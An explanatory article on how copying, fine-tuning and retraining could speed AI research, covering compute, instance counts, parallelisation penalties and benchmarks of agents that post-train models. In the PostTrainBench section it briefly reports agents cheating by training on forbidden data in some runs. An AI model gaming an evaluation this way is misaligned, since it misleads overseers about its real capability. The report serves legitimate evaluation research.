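# How AI development speed depends on copying, fine-tuning and rapid retraining

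## How AI models are built, and why copying might speed their development

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little while the program practises on data; no programmer chooses them. The trained weights are stored in a large file. The company that owns the file can copy it, change the weights somewhat with further training (fine-tuning), or train a new model to replace the old one (retraining).

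Human researchers can't be copied, fine-tuned or rapidly retrained. Educating one takes two decades or more, and what one researcher learns reaches colleagues slowly, through papers, talks and teaching. AI models now do some AI research, so it matters whether these methods make AI progress faster than human research alone would. Judging that requires knowing roughly how companies build a model and how much time and computing power each step takes.

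### From an idea to a released model

Research on a model begins well before the main training run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into steps. Researchers propose an idea, such as a change to the training method. They write the code and gather the data for an experiment, run it, and analyse the result, which often suggests the next idea. Most experiments use small models because testing an idea with a full-sized run is expensive.

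At the large companies, research scientists and research engineers share this work. According to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, the scientists choose hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing power. The engineers write and debug the code, watch running experiments for crashes, collect datasets and build the simulated environments in which models are trained. All of these tasks are research labour, whether a person or an AI system does them.

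The next step is pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. This is repeated across trillions of tokens. Leading companies keep most of the details secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models. Pretraining the larger one, which has 32 billion weights, took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them, or roughly a million chip-hours, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). Two short stages followed, one on a smaller selection of data and one to let the model handle longer documents, bringing the total to about 47 days.

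A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training trains it to do both. For Olmo 3, this meant fine-tuning on worked examples, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks that a program can score, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The team ran each stage several times with different settings, yet post-training took only about nine days in total.

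*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the project's environmental impact, describes how the institute developed a shared base into Olmo 3 Instruct, which follows instructions, and Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers. The institute pretrained the base once and built both models on copies of it.

Developers evaluate a model throughout this process. They use sets of test questions and tasks, known as benchmarks, to choose between candidate versions and, at the end, to decide whether the model is good enough and safe enough to release. For Olmo 3 Think, 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-weight model. That figure excludes the months of research beforehand, and Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading companies' models, so the example shows the order of the stages more reliably than how long they take elsewhere.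 After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. Toner and colleagues report that commercial developers often use a new model in their own research before releasing it to the public.

To use a model, a company loads its weights onto chips, which compute the model's answers. Each running copy is called an instance. A company can start as many instances as its chips will hold, and they all have the same skills and faults because they have the same weights.

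Every stage so far uses computing power, or compute. Training compute goes into the final runs that produce a model, experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, and the rest runs finished models for customers and, increasingly, for the company's own researchers. These uses overlap. Reinforcement learning, for example, needs one group of chips to run the model through its tasks and another to update the weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the Olmo 3 team also ran existing models for about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate training data. That is several times the chip-hours needed to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model, though the data generation used an older type of chip.

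### Where progress comes from

One way to improve a model is to spend more compute on training it, usually with more data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3, which was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2 and could write working code, while GPT-2 produced mostly incoherent text. The other way is to improve the software, which includes the model's design, the training method and many smaller choices around them. Adding more text of the same sort is part of scaling up, but filtering out junk or writing examples to teach a skill the model lacks is a software improvement.

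Software progress, then, means reaching the same capability with less training compute. Suppose that last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain benchmark score and this year's need 25. The efficiency gain is fourfold. If a company also doubles its training run, from 100 units to 200, its effective compute is

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute = 4 × 200 = 800 units.

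The new model should perform about as well as one trained with last year's methods on eight times last year's compute. Doubling the training compute accounts for a factor of two, and better ideas from people or AI systems account for the other factor of four. The case for copying researchers therefore rests mainly on software, because training methods can be improved through thought and experiments, while making more chips requires factories.

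The speed of software progress is hard to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of about 3× or 4× a year. They agree less than they appear to, because one is based on records of training compute, one is based on the prices of running models, and one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI gives its author's best guess as around 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Published estimates for pretraining alone range from 1.1× to 300×.

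A deeper problem, according to the same essay, is that a single multiplier assumes a better method helps equally at every scale, and some methods do not. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Some of the progress that seems to come from a stream of new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas becoming more effective as companies buy more chips. If so, extra researchers without extra compute would achieve less than the historical rate suggests. The essay also tentatively attributes most of the gain to better data, in which case the usual name for it, "algorithmic progress", would be somewhat misleading.

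### Three measures of pace

Software progress is an input. To see how fast the models themselves improve, researchers mostly use three measures, each with its own blind spot.

The broadest measure of development speed is how fast a combined benchmark index rises. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024. A straight line through the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 reaches about 166 by mid-September, matching the 166 that Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives for GPT-6 Astra that month.

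But a point on this scale has no meaning outside it, and we can't tell whether a ten-point gain today makes as much practical difference as one did in 2023. Benchmark questions are also more clearly defined than real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that the six included the two models at the top of the index.

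METR, an independent evaluation group, measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete. It gives models a set of tasks drawn largely from software engineering and research, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record and every 131 days since 2023. The earlier version of the test had given 165 days for the more recent period, so revising the test shortened the estimate by about a fifth.

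That sensitivity has grown as the models have improved. By February 2026, METR described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that too few were hard enough to separate the strongest models. The following month, METR corrected a statistical error, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. The essay *METR Time Horizons* calls this the best single benchmark available but notes that it measures only coding tasks, on which the companies concentrate their efforts. A model with a one-day horizon in programming may not have the same horizon in choosing research directions.

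The third measure is how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a capability first appears, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

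This figure matters most to anyone who wants to run many copies of a model. It overstates research progress, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when competitors cut their margins. The price-based estimate of software progress mentioned above, about 3× a year, is meant to exclude both effects. The figure also tracks only skills that models already have, so it doesn't change when a model can do something new, whatever the price.

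All three would rise if companies simply bought more chips, so a steep rise in any of them is not by itself evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI research. Measuring AI's contribution requires other evidence, from inside the companies and from experiments on productivity.

### The argument from copying

The case that models could speed their own development has five premises.

1. A company can copy a trained model for the cost of running the copy.
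2. An improvement that a company makes once can pass to every instance.
3. A new generation of models takes months to produce, whereas a new generation of human researchers takes decades.
4. More and better research labour yields faster progress, despite limits in compute, data and evaluation.
5. Faster progress produces better AI researchers, which speed progress again.

Premises 1 to 3 describe how the technology works and do not by themselves imply anything about speed. Ten thousand copies of a model that cannot do research are no more useful to a laboratory than one. Even capable instances do not automatically learn from each other as they run, so someone has to put a lesson into the weights, or into notes that every instance reads, before premise 2 applies. Running the copies in premise 1 also takes compute. Chan and colleagues expect that automated researchers could work in parallel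 around the clock, but only as far as the available compute allows.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. An idea still needs an experiment, the experiment needs chips, and somebody has to find out whether the new version is better. If those steps limit the pace of research, adding researchers will mostly lengthen the queue for experiments. Forethought names the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months that each training run takes as the two main obstacles, but argues that AI systems could find ways to run both experiments and training with fewer resources. If premise 4 holds and premise 5 fails, research moves to a faster pace and stays there. The pace keeps rising only if premise 5 also holds, and how long it could do so depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which is the subject of formal growth models.

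The fifth premise is the oldest, stated in the mid-1960s by I. J. Good, an early computer scientist. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity "could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion". Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research* describes a more gradual route, in which researchers hand over whatever work current models can usefully do, and each new generation arrives a little sooner and takes on more. Progress would then speed up with each round, long before any one system matched Good's description.

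Experts disagree about whether that process is under way. Some of the observers whom Toner and colleagues describe see its early stages in the present use of AI for research, while others see an improvement in tools, comparable to the move from paper to spreadsheets. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible but disagreed widely about how likely it is. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards near-complete automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

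## Copying a trained model: how much research labour it adds

A company can make an exact copy of a model's weights for almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a data-centre link can transfer in about 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. The expense is in the chips and electricity, which the company pays for as long as the copies run.

Many instances of a model can share one loaded copy of its weights. Each time the chips read the weights from memory, they compute the next token for many sessions at once. Ten thousand instances are therefore ten thousand separate sessions, each with its own task and text so far, running on far fewer loaded copies.

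Adding human researchers takes far longer than copying a model, and their average quality tends to fall as their numbers rise, because the best people are few. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a blog post by Greenblatt and Lifland, describes a hypothetical future AI company that has hired aggressively for several years to reach 4,000 researchers and engineers. About 300 of them have worked in AI for longer, and the company may employ a fifth of the 1,000 best people in the world, but most of the staff resemble typical technology workers. A company that copies a model can have 10,000 equally good instances within minutes and switch them off when the task ends.

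### How many instances a company can run

The usual estimate starts from the chips that trained the model. Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. To generate one token, the chips use each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2N operations. Training takes about 6N operations for each token, because after every prediction the chips also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and that takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction did. The whole training run comes to about 6ND operations. If the same chips spent the same length of time generating text, they would produce

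6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

The number of instances the company can run does not depend on the model's size, N. A model twice as large needs twice the arithmetic for each token, but the company also needed twice the computing power to train it on the same data in the same time.

Suppose D is 20 trillion tokens and training took 90 days. The cluster could then generate 60 trillion tokens in 90 days, or about 7.7 million a second. At 50 tokens a second for each instance, that is about 154,000 instances. The essay *Counting AGIs* similarly estimates how many human-level AI systems could exist at first by dividing the computing power available for them by the amount each one needs.

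The real number is lower because the chips do less arithmetic per second when generating text than in training. In training, the model processes whole passages at once, so the chips do a lot of arithmetic each time they read the weights from memory. During generation, a session can't start its next token until it has the last one, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. If they did a tenth as much arithmetic per second as in training (an illustrative figure), they could run about 15,000 instances instead of 154,000.

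Long contexts, meaning long stretches of text for the model to process, reduce the number further. To produce each new token, the model uses stored results for the earlier tokens in the session, and the 2N rule leaves out that work. The stored results also take up memory that other sessions could use. This matters for agents, which are instances that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tests how well chips run coding agents with contexts of a million tokens. In that test, over 95% of the results needed were already in storage. Reusing them saves arithmetic but requires enough memory to keep them.

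Model instances used for research also compete for chips with experiments and paying customers. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a run in which a team of 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, according to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who works on teams of agents. That averages 41 tokens a second for each agent, not far from the 50 in the estimate. The whole team used about 410,000 tokens a second, roughly a twentieth of what the example cluster could generate in theory.

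Another estimate starts from the supply of chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments from 2025 to 2027 of the fast memory that AI chips need to calculate how many chips manufacturers could build, then multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Using today's most capable models, those chips could supply as many working hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour job, so the range corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion.

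Those totals assume that all the chips made in three years run agents, so any one laboratory's research staff would get a small part of them. They also count hours of work without adjusting for its quality. Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could delay the use of the chips.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every five and a half months. Computing power, which counts only arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold. The capacity figure is higher because it uses an index, introduced in Li's (2026) *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A company that kept its share of the world's chips could therefore have run between four and five times as many instances at the end of the year as at the start, without improving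 its models.

### More, faster and better instances

A company with spare chips can run more instances or run the same number faster. Either way it gets more labour, but extra instances usually add less progress. People or programs that work at the same time can't build on results that the others don't have yet, and some of them do the same work twice. A faster worker takes the steps in order, each with the benefit of the last. Economists represent the loss from adding simultaneous workers, the parallelisation penalty, with an exponent:

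rate of progress = constant × L^λ

Here L is the number of workers and λ (lambda) usually lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, progress speeds up in proportion to the workforce. If it is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it about 16 times as fast. If it is 0.4, the same increases make progress about 1.3 and 6.3 times as fast.

If a company with 1,000 human researchers adds 15,000 instances, each as good as a person and no faster, it has 16 times the labour. That yields 5.3 times the progress if λ is 0.6 and 3 times if λ is 0.4. With 154,000 instances, the factors would be about 21 and 7.5. A tenfold error in the instance count therefore changes the answer by a factor of 2.5 to 4, and the value of λ matters about as much as the number of chips.

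Nobody knows the value of λ well. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for its value. A commenter on *Slow corporations* says 0.4 is about the harshest penalty they have heard of, and recalls that it came from studies of software engineering. At best, both numbers describe human teams.

Davidson and Houlden work out an example in which AI systems replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that labour and experiment compute each account for half of software progress and that compute stays fixed, so they apply a second exponent of 0.5 to the increase in labour. The extra copies then multiply the rate of progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8, and the extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. The combined 900-fold increase in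 labour makes progress only about 15 times as fast. They use a lower central value of 8 in their forecasts, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

A company can't always use extra chips to run each instance faster instead of running more instances. When a session runs faster, fewer sessions share each reading of the model's weights, so every token costs more. Each token also depends on the one before, which limits a session's speed however many chips are added. Extra chips therefore go mostly into extra instances, where the parallelisation penalty applies.

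The quality of instances matters as well as their number, because a better instance might choose an experiment that a thousand weaker ones would never propose. In human companies, a few exceptional researchers matter a great deal. If a company had a model as good as those researchers, it could fill every post with a copy.

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power to estimate the combined effect of having more, faster and better researchers.

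| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Some of the best, many ordinary hires | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years in total | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

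AutomatedCorp is NormalCorp, the company with 4,000 staff described earlier, after AI has taken over its research. Its AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. The company still owns 10 million chips, but in each of those working years the chips do only as much computing as 200,000 chips would in a calendar year.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. They argue that if losing that much speed, staff and talent slows progress tenfold, gaining a similar amount should speed it up at least tenfold. Their best guess for AutomatedCorp is 20-fold. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to be much slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to be hardly faster, has to explain why extra research labour stops being useful at about the level today's companies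 happen to have.

The comparison allows for a heavy parallelisation penalty. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many. Greenblatt and Lifland treat the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp as equal to the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, which implies a λ of about 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The 50-fold increase in staff then contributes a factor of only 3.2, so most of the predicted gain comes from speed.

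The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, and some more for coordinating better and handing easy jobs to weaker models. Patel equates the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run with 4,000 years of one person thinking full time. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is almost five months of full-time thinking each, done in less than four days, or about 40 times a person's pace. This supports the order of magnitude, but only as a count of tokens, and a model may need pages of reasoning for something that an expert sees at a glance.

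A more serious objection, from a commenter, is that SlowCorp would be slow partly because it had not adapted to its situation. It would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, and today's research methods would fail there because they suit today's ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had few, slow researchers and plentiful chips would have automated its searches and shortened its training runs long ago. AutomatedCorp would get no matching gain from the reverse situation. The commenter expects that even a well-adapted SlowCorp would be slower than a real company, but cannot guess by how much. This is a good reason to doubt the figures of 10 and 20, which rest on intuition about a company nobody has seen, but not to doubt the direction of the argument.

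### Whether the work of copies adds up

Copies of a model may duplicate each other's work, so counting each one as another researcher, as this section has done so far, could overstate the labour they add. One commenter on the thought experiment suggests that 1,000 AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over. Human groups also duplicate each other's work, but they start with different training and interests, whereas instances of one model start with the same weights and tend to try similar things first if they get similar instructions.

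Coordination takes labour too. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million, so a large team can't rely on everyone talking to everyone. A hierarchy solves that problem, but each member then knows less about the project as a whole. Someone also has to read the results, combine them and decide what to try next. The same commenter suspects that this work grows faster than the number of groups.

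The speedup from copying is also limited by how much of the work must be done in sequence. If a tenth of a project must be done this way, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Commenters on the thought experiment disagree about how much this limits AI research. Some think each discovery depends on the one before, so extra copies would hardly speed it up. Others think research can follow many paths at once, so a company that can afford the compute could find a way around most obstacles.

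Shared blind spots are a particular problem for copies. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. Two instances with the same weights may miss nearly the same errors, in which case the second review adds little. Shared blind spots can also limit discovery. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a set of problems. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whatever the problem, 300 attempts at each problem will solve any given one with a probability of 95%. If the model instead always solves the same 1% of the problems and never the rest, 300 attempts at each achieve no more than one.

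Greenblatt and Lifland accept that AI systems doing research could match any individual person and still do worse as a group than people do, because the systems think too much alike. Their estimate assumes that somebody has solved this problem. A company can partly address it by giving instances different instructions, letting each build up its own notes, or mixing several models, but the instances may still all overlook the same things.

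Sceptics sometimes point out, correctly, that asking five instances of a chatbot for research ideas doesn't produce ideas five times as good. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. On average, the best of five independent ideas is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread), and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. Two thousand times as many ideas therefore put the best one only a little over three times as far above average. If the instances are so alike that they share three-quarters of the variation in quality, the best of 10,000 ideas is only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and 23 independent researchers would do as well.

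A laboratory usually needs copies to do separate jobs, such as writing code, cleaning data and watching experiments, and rarely needs 10,000 answers to one question. Copies that do separate jobs add up much better than copies that compete to have the best idea. When a laboratory does need one exceptional idea, running many copies on the same question may be worth the extra computing, as long as somebody can recognise the best answer. The gain still grows slowly with the number of copies.

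The Navier–Stokes run is the strongest recent evidence that large teams of agents can work. Patel was surprised that 10,000 agents could collaborate without losing more efficiency to parallelisation, but acknowledged that the loss might in fact be large. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher in the interview, said that a team uses its tokens less efficiently than a single agent because no member has the whole context. Companies use teams because they are faster. A single agent also does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Brown added that "we don't have very good science" on teams of this size.

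So the run shows that a very large team can solve a very hard problem, but we can't work out λ from it. To measure λ, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to teams of 100 and 1,000 agents and compare how long each took. The case also favours copying, because mathematicians and proof-checking programs can check a proof without running an experiment, whereas testing an idea for a better training method usually takes chips and time.

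The research labour added also depends on how closely the copies resemble good human researchers. One participant in the discussion of the thought experiment argues that duplicated effort and narrow thinking already slow human laboratories, and that AI systems as good as the best people should cope with these problems at least as well. For example, they could repeat each other's work more exactly and would be more willing to experiment on their own working methods. But the participant concedes that the first systems able to automate AI research may not be as good as the best people in every respect. They might be less flexible and worse at noticing patterns, but compensate with speed and knowledge. Such systems would suffer more from a shared blind spot than a human team would.

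## Fine-tuning: changing a model without starting again

All copies of a model share its faults, but its owner can train the weights further and replace every copy with the corrected version. This fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than training a new model, because the existing model keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. How much fine-tuning speeds up development depends on how much ability it can add and whether it makes the model lose other abilities.

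### How further training changes a model

Fine-tuning on examples works like pretraining, except that the text consists of good answers that somebody has collected or written. Each token takes the same amount of computation, so training time depends on the number of tokens. A cluster that takes 90 days to train a model on 20 trillion tokens can fine-tune it on 2 billion in about 13 minutes.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts, so nobody has to supply the answer. The model attempts each task several times, and the training program compares each score with the average for that task. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so training strengthens each successful attempt in proportion to 0.75 and weakens each failed one in proportion to 0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model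 learns nothing. The method takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate all the attempts, and an attempt with hundreds of steps may yield only one score.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student is fine-tuned on them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers, and the teacher calculates the probability it would give each possible token at every step. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student gets feedback on every token it wrote, including its mistakes.

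The teacher can even be the same model with a hint. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding software company Cursor, explains how the company corrects an agent that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. One such error among hundreds of steps hardly affects the final score, so Cursor inserts a list of the available tools just before the error. The list makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool, and Cursor then trains the model to give the same probabilities without it.

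### Changes that leave the weights alone

A company can also get better work from a model without training it, by writing a better prompt, connecting the model to a web browser, letting it think longer, or having it produce many answers and pick the best. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats better prompts and tools, and tentatively fine-tuning, as improvements that take effect immediately.

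A company pays for fine-tuning once, and the improved model usually costs no more to run than the old one. Letting a model think longer before it answers requires no training, but it makes every answer more expensive. If a model has to think ten times as long, the same chips can finish only about a tenth as many tasks.

Developers can also train a model to do something they first achieved with a prompt. Coding agents often run out of context on long jobs, so developers may prompt a model to summarise the work so far. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train the agent to write its own summaries, rewarding those that led to good results. The trained summaries led to fewer errors than the prompted ones and used far fewer tokens.

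### Low-rank adaptation

A model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W becomes W + BA

A matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 numbers, or about 262,000, which is 0.4% as many as W. Their product is as large as W but much less flexible, because each of its columns is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B. B usually starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins.

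LoRA mainly saves memory. Training software stores several extra numbers for each weight it trains, such as running averages of past adjustments, and with LoRA it stores them for only 0.4% of the weights. The resulting adaptation is also small, at about 4 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model if the proportion is the same, and many adapted versions can share one loaded copy of the model.

The saving in arithmetic is smaller. Training a model with N weights takes 6N operations per token. About 2N run the model forwards, 2N carry the error back through its layers, and 2N calculate how to change the weights. LoRA avoids most of the last part, so it saves at most about a third of the arithmetic. It doesn't reduce the work of collecting examples, testing the result, or generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

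### How much capability post-training adds

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) compared methods for improving a trained model by their compute-equivalent gain. The gain is C′ ÷ C, where C is the compute used to train the model and C′ is the compute an unimproved model would need to match its improved score. Most of the methods it studied had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

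| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost, as a share of the original run | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |
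| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |

A gain of 20 for 0.1% of the training compute is remarkable, but it applies only to the skills those tests measure, whereas a 20-fold larger training run would improve the model at nearly everything. The instruction-following row shows how narrow a gain can be. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results without running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. They did not count the labour of developing each method.

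Since then, post-training has become one of the largest costs of building a model. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. Other companies still gained a lot from larger pretraining runs. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) presents the firm's estimate that, between early 2024 and late 2026, post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute rose from 5% to 55%, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%.

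Longer tasks account for part of the increase. In one day of a Microsoft training run that Lambert cites, the median attempt at a software engineering task lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns. Fine-tuning on examples may still take only minutes or hours, but reinforcement learning on tasks like these is a major training project.

Cursor's models show what that money can buy. Cursor made Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, but with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining had, and that coding scores kept rising. For Composer 2 and 2.5, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot had released publicly. Cursor trained it further on code and then applied reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that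 Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents.

So a company can get close to the leaders in one field without pretraining a model. But none of these results includes an estimate of compute-equivalent gain, so they don't show whether post-training still adds more capability per unit of compute than pretraining does. The companies' spending suggests they think it does.

### Agents that fine-tune other models

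If AI agents could do post-training themselves, a laboratory could improve its models with less human labour. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can by giving each agent a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agent had to find the data, write the training code and submit the new weights without help. The rules barred it from training on the test questions or submitting somebody else's model. The test covered all 28 combinations of four pretrained models, with up to 4 billion weights, and seven benchmarks.

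In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short Python programs. It found about 200,000 examples and started training, but its command timed out after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done. With four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again, which raised the score from 0% to 29%. A final round with 30,000 examples raised it to 37%. Claude's own tokens cost $4.62.

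The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' official post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The comparison is uneven because the developers had expert teams and, typically, thousands of chip-hours, but they had to make a model that was good at many things, while the agent had to improve on only one benchmark. On function calling (writing a correct request to another program), one agent brought a Google model to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

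Some of the improvement needed no training. When Rank and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt, the untrained models averaged 18.1%. On school maths and Python, the examples worked better than the training Opus 4.6 gave the models. On function calling, the examples left the models at 1.7%, while Opus 4.6's training brought them to 75.9%. A modest rise in the average score may therefore show only that an agent has taught a model to answer in the right format.

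Some agents also cheated. An automated judge flagged Opus 4.6 for using forbidden data in 12 of 84 runs, and those runs received the untrained model's score.

Scores have risen since. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, includes results for one of the four pretrained models, Qwen3-4B:

| | Average | Function calling | School maths | Competition maths | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
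| Untrained model, % | 4.5 | 0 | 21.1 | not given | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as agent, % | 30.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 16.7 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as agent, % | 36.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| Official version, % | 44.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 26.7 | 49.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the official one. In March, Opus 4.6 had closed 36% of the gap across all four models. The two figures cover different sets of models, so the rise is only approximate. OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-5.6 Sol by November, and the best current agent might well do better.

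Several projects help agents do post-training by improving the tools and instructions around them, for example by keeping a shared record of which data an agent has tried. Researchers have also begun to train agents for this job. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates large numbers of post-training tasks, which developers can use to train an agent's weights.

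A laboratory could run hundreds of these fine-tuning jobs at once, each making a model better at a different thing. That would produce hundreds of specialist models, but combining all their skills in a single model is harder.

### Whether a lesson reaches every instance

The argument from copying holds only if an improvement made once can pass to every instance. But what an instance learns while working is lost when its session ends, unless the instance saves it in notes or a developer trains it into the weights.

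*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes Cursor's fast system for training such lessons into the weights. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and turns their reactions into scores. It then updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. In trials with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

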